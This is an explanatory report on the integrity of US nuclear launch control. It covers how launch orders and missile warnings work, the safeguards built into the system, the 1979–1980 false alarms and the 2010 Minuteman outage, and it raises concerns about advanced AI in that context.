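# The integrity of US nuclear launch control and its exposure to advanced AI

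## How a US nuclear launch order works and what integrity means

The United States has nuclear weapons for its submarines, bombers and silo-based missiles, and only the President may order their use. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, networks, command centers, procedures and people through which the President receives warning of an attack and gives nuclear orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3, the Department of Defense expects the system to make authorized use of the weapons possible and to guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use.

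Computers now do much of this work. A warning of incoming missiles or an order to launch arrives as data, and the person who must act on it may have only minutes to judge whether it is true. In computer science, a system has integrity when no unauthorized or accidental action changes it or its data, so that an order or a warning is what it appears to be. Advances in artificial intelligence have added the worry that AI models might expose flaws in launch control, either from outside, as tools for finding software weaknesses, or from inside, as components of the system.

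### The parts of NC3

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, divides the system into four parts. The sensors are satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and ground radars that track missiles in flight. Command and control consists of the posts from which leaders direct the forces. The main ones are the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and US Strategic Command's operations center in Omaha, and aircraft can take over if an attack destroys them. Transport carries communications over phone lines, undersea cables, satellites, and radio. The fourth part is the forces themselves, which the Pentagon calls shooters.

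The US nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) grew program by program over decades, without an overall design. Estimates of its size vary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), published in May, gave 204 separate ground, space and airborne systems, and the edition eight months later cites an estimate of 250. The Pentagon is very unlikely to have added 46 systems in that time, so the difference presumably lies in what is counted. The Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining and modernizing NC3 to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. It estimates that operating and modernizing nuclear forces will cost $946 billion over ten years, a figure the Congressional Research Service repeats in its primer on those forces.

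The silo missiles are intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force*, reports 400 of them, each with one warhead, based on figures from 2018. Air Force crews monitor and can launch the missiles from underground launch control centers. Each center is primarily responsible for about ten missiles, and a second center monitors the commands it sends.

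### From a sensor report to a launch

The political scientist Peter Feaver divides launch decisions into those where the military wakes up the President and those where the President wakes up the military. Planners built NC3 for the first kind. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, gives a full public account of how a decision of that kind would unfold.

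Infrared satellites detect a launch, and ground stations pass the data to Strategic Command, the Pentagon's command center and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Most of the events the satellites detect are harmless. According to ground controllers cited by Borja, one satellite system detects about 8,000 infrared events a year, and only about 200 of them are missile launches of any kind.

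Warning officers must therefore sort the events. A 2011 Strategic Command instruction describes this work as detection (picking an event out of background noise such as solar glare), discrimination (working out whether it threatens anyone the United States protects) and notification (telling the command centers). It acknowledges that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) summarizes the instruction, which the Nautilus Institute obtained in redacted form under the Freedom of Information Act. Newer rules may have replaced it.

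Their main safeguard is dual phenomenology, the confirmation of a warning by two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical principles, typically infrared satellites and radar. Solar glare may look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce a missile track on radar, so a single natural cause is unlikely to mislead both. The method protects against sensor errors, but much less against errors in the computers that combine the two data streams and display the result.

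If the officers are confident enough, they bring in more senior people and eventually the President, who joins an emergency conference by secure line. The commander of Strategic Command would probably brief the President on the options. If the discussion turns to nuclear strikes, the Pentagon's command center convenes a formal decision conference. The President can choose from a book of prepared strike plans, ask for a new plan if time allows, or wait. Advisers may object, but according to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

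The President then confirms their identity with a code on a card. This code, which popular accounts call "the nuclear codes", does not itself launch anything. The command center turns the order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, which contains the chosen plan, the time of launch, codes that let crews check the message, and codes that unlock the weapons. Crews compare the message with codes they keep in a locked safe. For ICBMs, five crews of two officers each control a squadron of fifty missiles. The missiles launch when two of the five crews turn their keys, so one crew cannot launch them alone, but two crews can launch them even if the other three refuse.

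Several analysts have estimated how long these steps take. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out a timeline that Knight-Boyle draws on. Jeffrey Lewis, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, worked backward from the flight time of a Russian missile. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risk, has published its own timeline.

| Step | Published time | Source |
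|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Almost at once | Knight-Boyle |
| Warning crews decide whether to report an event upward | Under 5 minutes | Borja |
| Radars can pick up ICBMs in mid-flight | About 10 minutes after launch | Knight-Boyle |
| The President weighs the options | Under 10 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| The same step, lower estimate | 2 to 3 minutes at best | Nuclear Threat Initiative |
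| The command center sends the order | About 1 minute | Knight-Boyle |
| US ICBMs launch | As little as 2 minutes after the order | Blair |
| US submarine missiles launch | 12 minutes, or about 15, after the order | Lewis; Knight-Boyle |
| Attacking missiles arrive from Russia | About 30 minutes after launch | Congressional Research Service |
| Attacking missiles arrive from submarines nearer the US coast | Perhaps half that | Congressional Research Service |

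Lewis subtracts the time that US missiles need to launch from the 30-minute flight time, which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes. Detection, assessment and the conference call must all happen within that period. The other estimates are lower and count only the time left for the President. They still differ widely from each other, and none of them is a measurement, since the attack they describe has never happened.

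The table shows that confirmation by radar, a second kind of sensor, comes roughly ten minutes into a thirty-minute flight. Knight-Boyle notes that a President under that much pressure might decide before the ground systems report. Waiting for this confirmation, the best check on a false warning, uses up time the President needs to think.

When the President initiates a launch order without an incoming attack, there is far less time pressure. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received such an order unexpectedly would first ask what had happened and why the President was considering nuclear weapons. The law also obliges them to refuse an illegal order. Bad data is most dangerous when people have ten minutes rather than an hour, because they have less time to catch errors.

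### Integrity among the properties of a dependable system

Computer security textbooks name three aims, and Borja explains each using first an online bank and then the ICBM force. Confidentiality means that a system discloses information only to people entitled to it. A bank violates confidentiality if it shows strangers an account holder's balance. For the same reason, the Air Force keeps secret the details of how its ICBMs might be vulnerable to cyberattack.

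At a bank, integrity means that the balance on the screen matches the balance in the account. A thief or a random malfunction could change the number, so the definition covers both attacks and accidents. A nuclear example is the set of separate codes required to arm, target and launch an ICBM. The crew in a launch control center does not hold all of them, and the President's own code reportedly exists only in physical form, not on any computer. Some textbooks list authenticity, the assurance that users are who they claim to be, as a separate property. For a launch order, integrity and authenticity are hard to separate, because an order the President did not give is false even if the network delivers it perfectly. The US defense act for fiscal 2025 also uses the word, in a statement on AI and "the integrity of nuclear safeguards".

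Availability means that the system works promptly whenever authorized users need it. An online bank that opens only during branch hours lacks availability. The ICBM force relies on duplication for availability. Orders can travel by telephone, satellite or radio, and if one launch control center fails, another in the squadron can take over its missiles.

These aims come from defending systems against attackers. Engineers who work on dependable computing also consider failures caused by wear, error and incompetence, so they add three properties. One is reliability, the ability to perform the correct function. A bank that occasionally transfers the wrong sum is unreliable. The Air Force tests the reliability of its ICBMs with launches from Vandenberg in California and with simulated launches in the silos, which exercise the electronics up to the point of ignition.

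Safety means that the system does no harm, whether or not it does what its operators intended. For example, a customer who sends money to the wrong account by mistake should not suffer irreparable loss. One contested safety measure in the ICBM force is to store open-ocean targets in the missiles during peacetime, so that an accidental launch would strike no country. Bruce Blair, in a passage Borja quotes, dismissed this as "little more than public relations" because crews can switch to wartime targets about as easily as changing a television channel. His criticism is fair for deliberate launches, authorized or not, but the measure still has some worth against a purely accidental launch.

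Maintainability is the ease with which people can repair or update a system. Borja judges it the hardest of the six for ICBMs. A missile under maintenance cannot cover its target, so planners schedule the work weeks or months ahead and may have to assign its target to another missile, which they typically arrange 45 days in advance. Known software flaws can therefore remain unfixed far longer in a missile than in an office computer.

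A system can have one of these properties and lack another. Borja and Ramana, in an article for physicists, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in December 1999. Its software mistook turbulence in the Martian atmosphere for touchdown and shut off the engines that were slowing the descent. The software was reliable, in that it did exactly what its specification required, but it was not safe.

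Secrecy can cause similar damage. In tests, a replacement guidance computer for US ICBMs gave inaccurate guidance, which engineers traced to rounding and truncation errors in the software. Borja and Ramana think the most likely root cause was an incomplete specification, and they point out that engineers without clearance often have to work from unclassified descriptions of what a weapon should do. The link between secrecy and the errors is their inference, not a finding of the tests, but confidentiality could plausibly make a project less reliable.

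A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone make a system do what it should not, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw. Someone who finds a vulnerability may still be far from having an exploit if designers have built defenses in layers. Borja, for example, uses public documents to describe several kinds of vulnerability in the ICBM force, but says that none of them would let an attacker retarget and launch a missile.

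An air gap is the physical separation of a computer or network from the internet. It reduces exposure to outsiders, but data still have to get in and out somehow. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, means training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. These networks learn their behavior from examples rather than from rules a programmer writes out, which makes them harder to check than ordinary software.

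### Why integrity counts for so much

Once it has left the silo, a nuclear-armed missile "cannot be recalled or aborted", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Use Authority*. Most computer systems rely on correcting problems afterward, with logs, refunds and backups. A bank, for example, can usually reverse a fraudulent transfer. Launch control can't correct a launch afterward, so all the checking has to happen beforehand, and within minutes in the case the system was built for.

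A loss of integrity could start a war in two ways. The first is a false order, in which crews accept a message as the President's although the President never gave it. The codes, the safes and the two-officer crews all help guard against this. The second is a false warning, in which the President gives a real order because the screens show missiles that do not exist. The codes offer no protection here, because the order is authentic and crews have no reason to doubt it. The safeguards against a false warning are dual phenomenology, the judgment of the warning officers and the President's willingness to wait.

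The value of that willingness is disputed. The United States keeps the option of launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before the attacking missiles arrive. The option exists largely because ICBMs sit in fixed silos that an enemy can target. Knight-Boyle quotes former defense secretary William Perry and his co-author Tom Collina, who argue that high alert and the threat of losing the silo missiles could leave a President without good options. In the defense act for fiscal 2019, Congress ordered a study of ways to give the President more time to decide. Chambers, Warden and colleagues, who wrote the study, name a launch on false warning among the fears behind the request.

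The Council on Foreign Relations reports that defenders of the current posture reply that US forces can survive a first attack and that nothing requires a President to launch on warning. A President who waited an hour would still have the submarines at sea. According to the Congressional Research Service, some also doubt that any President would read ambiguous data as an all-out attack in today's conditions.

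These replies are good reasons to think a false warning is less likely to start a war than the timetable alone suggests. But they depend on how one person would behave in a few minutes that no one has lived through. They also assume that the bad data would look ambiguous. A system with poor integrity could produce a false warning that looked clear, which would be a harder test.

### The always/never requirement

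Launch control must deliver the President's real orders to the crews as well as prevent false launches. If preventing false launches were the only goal, the weapons could be stored in pieces. But failing to deliver a real order would be a grave failure for deterrence, which tries to prevent an attack by assuring the attacker of an unacceptable reply. Cortino and Murphy explain that deterrence depends on a credible guarantee that US forces can strike under any circumstances, including after a surprise attack has damaged the network. An enemy who believed it could block or garble the President's order might see less to fear in striking first.

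This leads to the always/never requirement, which is that nuclear weapons must always work when the President properly orders their use and must never work otherwise. The "never" half depends on integrity and safety, and the "always" half depends on availability and reliability. The two halves compete because each added check on an order is one more thing that can fail or take too long when the order is real. Permissive action links, the locks that keep a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code, are a familiar example.

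The warning system involves the same tension. Under the 2011 instruction that Hayes analyzes, the balance between detecting events and reporting false ones is adjustable, and Strategic Command set it differently for different users. Commanders overseas, who face short-range missiles with short flight times, accepted more false reports in return for speed. For warning of an attack on the United States itself, the drafters wrote that "there is little room for error". In peacetime, they also required operators of the regional warning system to take two separate actions to release a missile report, so that no one would send one by accident. In a crisis or a war, the site commander could reduce the two actions to one, which favored speed when a mistaken report would do the most harm.

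The conflict is starkest in the case of a lock on the silos. Maintenance teams already insert extra pins or set a switch by hand so that an ICBM cannot launch while they work on it. Borja considers what would happen if the Air Force left such devices in place every day. This would make the missiles safer, because someone would have to go to the missile and remove the device before an electronic fault or a false message elsewhere in the network could launch it.

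Locking the missiles would delay a launch, because a team would have to visit each silo before its missile could fly. The silos are far apart and usually have no crew on site. Borja puts the delay at minutes to hours, depending on how many people are available. If the President gave the order twenty minutes after a Russian launch, unlocked missiles, which need about two minutes, would be gone before the warheads arrived, while most locked ones would still be in their silos.

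Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what one thinks the silo missiles are for. If they are valuable because they can launch on warning, keeping them locked day to day would remove most of that value. If submarines can guarantee retaliation, then "always" still holds for the nuclear force as a whole, and the locks would also spare the President a ten-minute decision that no one is well placed to make. Borja and Ramana favor safety even when it reduces availability, and would go further by storing warheads apart from their missiles. Supporters of prompt launch argue, according to the Congressional Research Service, that having both quick and delayed options strengthens deterrence. The Air Force uses the physical devices during maintenance and otherwise relies on codes, crews and procedures to keep an armed missile in its silo.

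## Codes, locks and false warnings, 1960 to 1992

Most of these codes and procedures date from the 1960s, and the first locks were meant for weapons in Europe, not for missiles in American silos. The United States was placing nuclear weapons with NATO forces, including allied units, sometimes with only a few American guards to keep foreign troops from taking a weapon. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the locks were a response to fears that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one". President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to the allies until there were plans to install locks.

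Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying "permissive links" for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands. The order covered weapons for US as well as allied forces, so the locks would also restrain American officers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that developed the locks, first called them "prescribed action links" but changed the word to "permissive" as a concession to the Chiefs, because it sounded less restrictive.

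### What each safeguard is for

A permissive action link protects against someone who has the weapon without the code, such as a thief or a rebellious unit, but not against someone who has both.

The two-person rule is meant to guard against a lone insider. It requires two qualified people to be present whenever anyone comes near a nuclear weapon or its controls, so that each can watch the other. The second person may stop a colleague who is deranged or acting under threat, or catch an honest mistake.

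Crews guard against false orders with sealed authentication codes, which they keep in locked safes. The seal shows whether anyone has already opened the codes.

Requiring more than one crew to agree guards against both officers in a launch control center going wrong together. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the ICBM force today, calls each crew's decision a launch vote. One of its officers compares enabling a missile, the step that requires an unlock code, to cocking a pistol; in that comparison, the launch votes correspond to pulling the trigger.

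None of these measures protects against a false warning.

### Were the Minuteman codes set to zeros?

The Air Force began putting Minuteman missiles in silos in 1962. The Department of Defense's August memorandum *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed the decision on whether to fit the missiles with locks until officials had a feasibility report.

Bruce Blair, whose launch timeline appears above, later said that the locks were a formality once installed. In a 2004 essay, he wrote that the Air Force had set the unlock code to eight zeros because it worried more about delaying a proper launch than about an improper one. Blair had some direct knowledge. According to the National Park Service, he was a launch officer during his Air Force service from 1972 to 1974. His group had ten Minuteman missiles, and he had backup responsibility for forty more.

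Press reports revived the claim in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force whether it was true for the years 1962 to 1977. The military answered that such a code "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile), according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) accused the Air Force of misleading Congress. He cited a 1973 technical manual and, more tellingly, the official history of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and ICBMs. To save money, SAC wanted to employ fewer launch officers and, in return, let one member of a crew sleep during a shift. That weakened the two-person rule, so in 1977 SAC compensated by removing the enabling code from the launch control centers and having it sent with the launch order.

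The history is good evidence because SAC's own historians wrote it decades before the dispute. The passage Blair quotes doesn't give the digits. He bases his claim that zeros unlocked the missiles partly on the manual and partly on his own and other crew members' memories, which the Air Force flatly contradicts. But the history's account of SAC removing the code from the launch centers implies that the code had been there. Whatever the digits were, the lock did little to restrain crews who kept its code in the same room. Until 1977, the main protection against a rogue crew was therefore the second officer and the other crews in the squadron.

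### The warning network in 1979

Missile-warning radars produced false warnings almost from the start. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which generated a report of a missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), officers quickly realized it was false. In 1972 NORAD began linking the separate warning systems into a network at its headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, and an error in one computer could then reach several command posts at once.

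By 1979, missile warning data went to four main posts: NORAD, SAC headquarters in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command center and an alternate center in Maryland. According to Senators Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), satellites and the coastal radars that looked for submarine-launched missiles fed all four directly. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, which analyzed the data and sent the results on. Officers at SAC could therefore check NORAD's report of a submarine attack against data straight from the sensors, but radar evidence of an ICBM attack reached them only through NORAD.

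When something looked odd, duty officers held a missile display conference by phone. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences and 78 more about detections that might threaten North America. If the threat seemed possible, senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs joined a threat assessment conference. The last level, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the President, but no one had ever called one.

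Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980. One came in October 1979, after a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launch. Another came in March 1980, after the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise and the path of one looked unusual. Faults in NORAD's computers caused the other two, in November 1979 and June 1980.

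Even the October alarm, the least known of these, reached the White House staff. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at four in the morning about a missile off the coast of Oregon. Odom said the experience made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

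### November 1979: a simulated attack

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from a training scenario. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the President's airborne command post took off without the President or the defense secretary.

*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that when officers checked with the sensors, radar sites had detected no attack, and that relations with Moscow were calm enough for people to have doubts from the start. After six minutes, satellite data had failed to confirm the attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought a false alarm very likely almost from the start.

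According to the National Security Archive, the false warning occurred when NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. The Archive calls the usual explanation, that a technician loaded the wrong tape, a distortion. NORAD's commander could not say whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault, and acknowledged that no one could reproduce the exact failure.

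Either way, NORAD was running tests on the computers it also used for real warnings. Its officials had seen the danger earlier and asked for a separate test computer, but were refused the money. After the alarm, they got a separate test center in Colorado Springs. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, the General Accounting Office (GAO) put the center's cost at $16 million and judged that this type of false alert should not recur.

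The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially troubled by press reports that top American leaders had not been told at the time. The US government officially replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. But Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, wrote privately that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

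### June 1980: a failed chip

A faulty 46-cent part caused the next false alarms. On May 28, 1980, SAC's warning screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the alternate center's screen showed 9,000 for about as long. No one raised the alert, but NORAD began an investigation. The fault returned early on June 3 and lasted about half an hour. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described these events to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

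| Time after the first false display | What happened on June 3 |
|---|---|
| At once | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles |
| Soon afterward | A display shows 220 ICBMs, all of which have supposedly already landed |
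| Later in the alarm | Officers call a threat assessment conference, and Pacific Command launches its airborne command post |
| 32 minutes | The conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater found that staff at every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers didn't develop as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks.

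Investigators traced the fault to a communications device at NORAD that turned the results of the analysis into messages for the other posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD continuously sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its officers saw nothing wrong and could not know what the other posts were seeing.

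The chip was the most likely cause, but it did not explain every false count. Random 2s account for the counts of 200 and 2,020 missiles, but not for the 9,000 on May 28 or the 6 on June 6. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

A well-known story about these alarms probably dates from the night of June 3. Robert Gates, a former White House staff member, recalled Brzezinski telling him that Odom had woken Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the President when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, but the sudden jump in the count and the hour fit June 3 well, since that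 alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The story is secondhand, but if it is roughly right, a false warning came within a minute of reaching the President after duty officers had already begun to doubt it.

On June 6 NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false data appeared again. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs. A software patch installed after the first alarm did not catch the error. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft a second time, although everyone involved now knew the equipment was faulty. NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the displays, but SAC's alert lasted 17 minutes.

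### What was changed, and how dangerous it had been

NORAD moved to a backup computer with different hardware and software, then changed the line-check messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings. It added programs to check that each outgoing message matched the data that went into it, and a display that let its officers see what they were sending. The command posts kept a voice line open at all times so that they could compare screens. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bomber force at any sign of attack. Now, in most conditions, the officer would first compare NORAD's report with data direct from the sensors.

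These changes mostly repaired integrity. The old message format was also a safety flaw, because a single failed part could turn a routine test into a false report of war. With the new format, more had to fail before a test could produce such a report.

Opinions on the danger differed. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war. In their view, people had read the data correctly, and SAC's orders to its crews were a prudent step that left many decisions to make before any attack. GAO wrote in 1981 that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified four years later that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

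The senators were right that nobody prepared to launch missiles in response. But good judgment had only weak control over events. On June 3 everyone thought the warning was false, yet the duty officer still called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explain this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference also triggered a standard list of actions, so Pacific Command's aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

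Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that luck played a part, because officers might have trusted the screens more if a Soviet missile test or a political crisis had coincided with the alarm. In his view, officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting that the organization had designed parts of the system badly. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. An enemy could do harm with enough bad data to make the officers doubt a true warning, even without producing a convincing false one.

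Accounts also differed on why the computers were so poor. The system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, and it was five years late. Hart and Goldwater blamed slow purchasing rules and wanted an exemption from them. GAO found that purchasing had taken a normal amount of time. It blamed divided management and an order from the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force that NORAD use standard military computers, which could not do the job.

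### Why independent sensors help, and when they don't

A worked example shows how much a second sensor can add. It uses Borja's earlier figures of about 8,000 infrared events a year, 200 of them missile launches. Suppose a sensor correctly flags 99% of launches and wrongly flags 1% of the other events. These error rates are invented for illustration.

The sensor catches 198 of the 200 launches and flags 78 of the 7,800 harmless events, which makes 276 alarms. About 72% of the alarms (198 ÷ 276) are real launches. More than a quarter are false, even though the sensor is right 99% of the time, because harmless events are much more common than launches.

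A second sensor with the same error rates reduces false alarms if an alarm counts only when both sensors raise it. If their errors are independent, both will flag a harmless event 1% of 1% of the time, or once in 10,000, which leaves less than one false alarm a year. But the pair misses about four launches instead of two, a small example of the conflict between "always" and "never".

The benefit of checking one sensor against another depends almost entirely on the sensors failing independently. If half of the first sensor's false alarms came from software that handles data from both, the second sensor couldn't filter those out, because the same fault would make it appear to agree.

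| Arrangement | Launches flagged | Other events flagged | Share of alarms that are real launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 198 | 78 | 72% |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 196 | Under 1 | Over 99% |
| Two sensors, with half the false alarms from shared software | 196 | About 39 | 83% |

The shared fault removes more than half of the improvement. If all the false alarms came from shared software, the second sensor would not help against them.

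The event counts are old. The figure of 8,000 also appears in *Proclamation establishes December 4 as Space-based Missile Warning Day* (Nowakowski, about 2015), an Air Force article. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported more than 300 missile events among more than 10,000 events, which would raise the share of a single sensor's alarms that are right only to about 75%. There are now many more launches to track. A general quoted by Buckley Space Force Base (2025), home of the unit that runs the warning satellites, said the unit had tracked thousands of launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years. If one event in ten were a launch, about 92% of a single sensor's alarms would be right.

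Sensors can also correctly detect a missile launch that is not an attack, as they did with the Soviet training launches of March 1980. No nuclear missile attack on the United States has ever happened, so every warning of one has been false, however well the sensors worked.

In June 1980, the satellites and radars worked properly, but a shared fault introduced an error after NORAD had combined their data. Officers could recognize the error because they also had displays that bypassed the faulty device. A system that merged all the data into one display would be easier to read, but it would remove that check.

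### WarGames and the 1984 directive

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from tests and broken equipment. The 1983 film *WarGames* depicted one caused by an outsider. A teenager connects to a NORAD computer from home and starts what seems to be a game, and a simulated Soviet attack appears on the command post's screens. A simulation had actually appeared on NORAD's screens less than four years before the film came out.

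President Reagan watched the film at Camp David in June 1983. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that a few days later Reagan asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether such a thing could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported about a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought.

In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a national policy for protecting government computers and communications and gave the National Security Agency a leading role. The directive covered government systems in general, so it was not a finding that anyone could break into launch control. Representative Jack Brooks, who had requested GAO's study of the false alarms, objected to giving a military intelligence agency influence over civilian computers. In 1987 Congress gave responsibility for unclassified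 civilian systems to the National Bureau of Standards.

### Gosler's judgment

Keeping outsiders away from equipment does not protect against flaws already in it. Sandia designs many of the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, including their locks. By the 1980s, engineers were building microcontrollers, small computers on a single chip, into such equipment. James Gosler, who worked on the security of these parts at Sandia, concluded that complex microcontrollers could no longer be declared free of vulnerabilities.

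Inspectors can try every position of a simple mechanical lock, but they cannot test every state of even a small chip. A chip with 1,000 bytes of memory has 8,000 bits, each of which can be 0 or 1, so its memory can be in 2<sup>8000</sup> different states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Engineers can prove that a design has certain properties, but they must first think of the right properties and then trust that the finished chip matches the design.

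Gosler also tested the idea on people. He hid flaws in fairly small programs and challenged skilled evaluators to find them, and they failed. Their failure means that a clean inspection shows only that the inspectors found nothing. Not every microcontroller necessarily has a flaw someone could use, let alone an existing exploit. Designers who accept this limit on inspection have to restrict what one bad component can do, for example by making a launch depend on separate codes and on people in different places.

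### The first fail-safe review

An independent review can examine all these safeguards together. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* defines a fail-safe review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination meant to make nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use.

The United States carried out its first nuclear fail-safe review between 1990 and 1992. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered it, and Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led it. One gap at the time was that missile submarines had no locks requiring a code from outside the boat. They relied on a valid message and on several crew members acting together. The Navy had long resisted such locks because a submarine that could not receive the code after an attack could not carry out a real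 order. After the review, the Pentagon decided to fit the submarines with coded control devices, aiming to finish by 1997.

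## From the 2010 missile outage to the Pentagon's cyber reviews, 2010 to 2019

The locks that the Pentagon ordered for submarines after the first fail-safe review guarded against launches the President had not authorized. Launch control can also fail because of a simple hardware fault. On October 23, 2010, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with fifty nuclear missiles for just under an hour because a circuit card did not sit properly in its slot.

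### Fifty missiles out of contact

The fifty Minuteman III missiles formed one squadron, a ninth of the ICBM force at the time. Buried cables connect the squadron to its five launch control centers. The missiles constantly transmit their status, and the centers take turns using the line. On October 23, a fault in one center's computer jammed the line for all five. According to Borja, the crews could see the missiles only as "down", and only the security cameras at the silos showed that none had launched.

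Lieutenant General Frank Klotz, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, told reporters that contact returned after crews isolated the faulty center and shut it down, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*.

Officials said that the missiles could not have launched by accident and that there was no sign of hacking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). A Pentagon spokesman told the Associated Press (2010) and other reporters that the outage was "not a significant disruption", and the Air Force said it had never lost the ability to launch the missiles. John Noonan, a former missile officer at Warren, disagreed, calling the outage "a very serious reliability issue", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

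The officials were talking about safety and availability, and Noonan about reliability, so both could be right. In 300 shifts of 24 hours, Noonan had seen a crew lose contact with a single missile only three or four times. If missiles lost contact independently at anything like that rate, fifty would almost never do so together, so the cause had to be something they shared.

Within weeks, Air Force investigators traced the outage to a replacement card in one computer that was an eighth of an inch short of fully seated. "This scenario sounded very familiar," they wrote in a November 15 report quoted in Burns (2013), *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*. In 1998 a different loose card in the same type of computer had caused similar trouble. Engineers had then recommended a new installation procedure and a study of possible hardware changes. One of their ideas was to lay a straightedge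 across the tops of the cards after replacing any of them, to check that they were fully seated. The 2010 investigators thought this might have prevented the outage completely, but the Air Force had never carried out some of the 1998 recommendations.

In 2011 the Air Force spent more than $10 million on the problem. It bought equipment to detect jamming on the line, updated the operating software, and added hardware that holds the cards in place and lets technicians inspect them.

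The card was a replacement, so the repair itself introduced the fault. Any maintenance visit can do the same, which is a reason to check the work before a crew relies on it. The Air Force had known of an inexpensive check for twelve years but had no way to make sure that written recommendations became part of technicians' routine.

The outage also exposed a limit of duplicate equipment. The other centers in a squadron can easily take over when a failed one stops transmitting, but this one kept interfering with a line that all five needed. The crews got their best evidence from cameras that did not depend on that line, much as officers in June 1980 had relied on displays that bypassed NORAD's faulty device.

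During the 2010 outage, crews could not monitor their missiles, so they could not confirm that the missiles were in the state they should be. No one changed an order or a warning, so this was not a loss of integrity in the usual sense.

### What five reviews covered

The same year, President Obama ordered an assessment of whether the land-based missiles were vulnerable to cyberattack. Borja gives its code name as Red Domino. Its conclusions are still secret.

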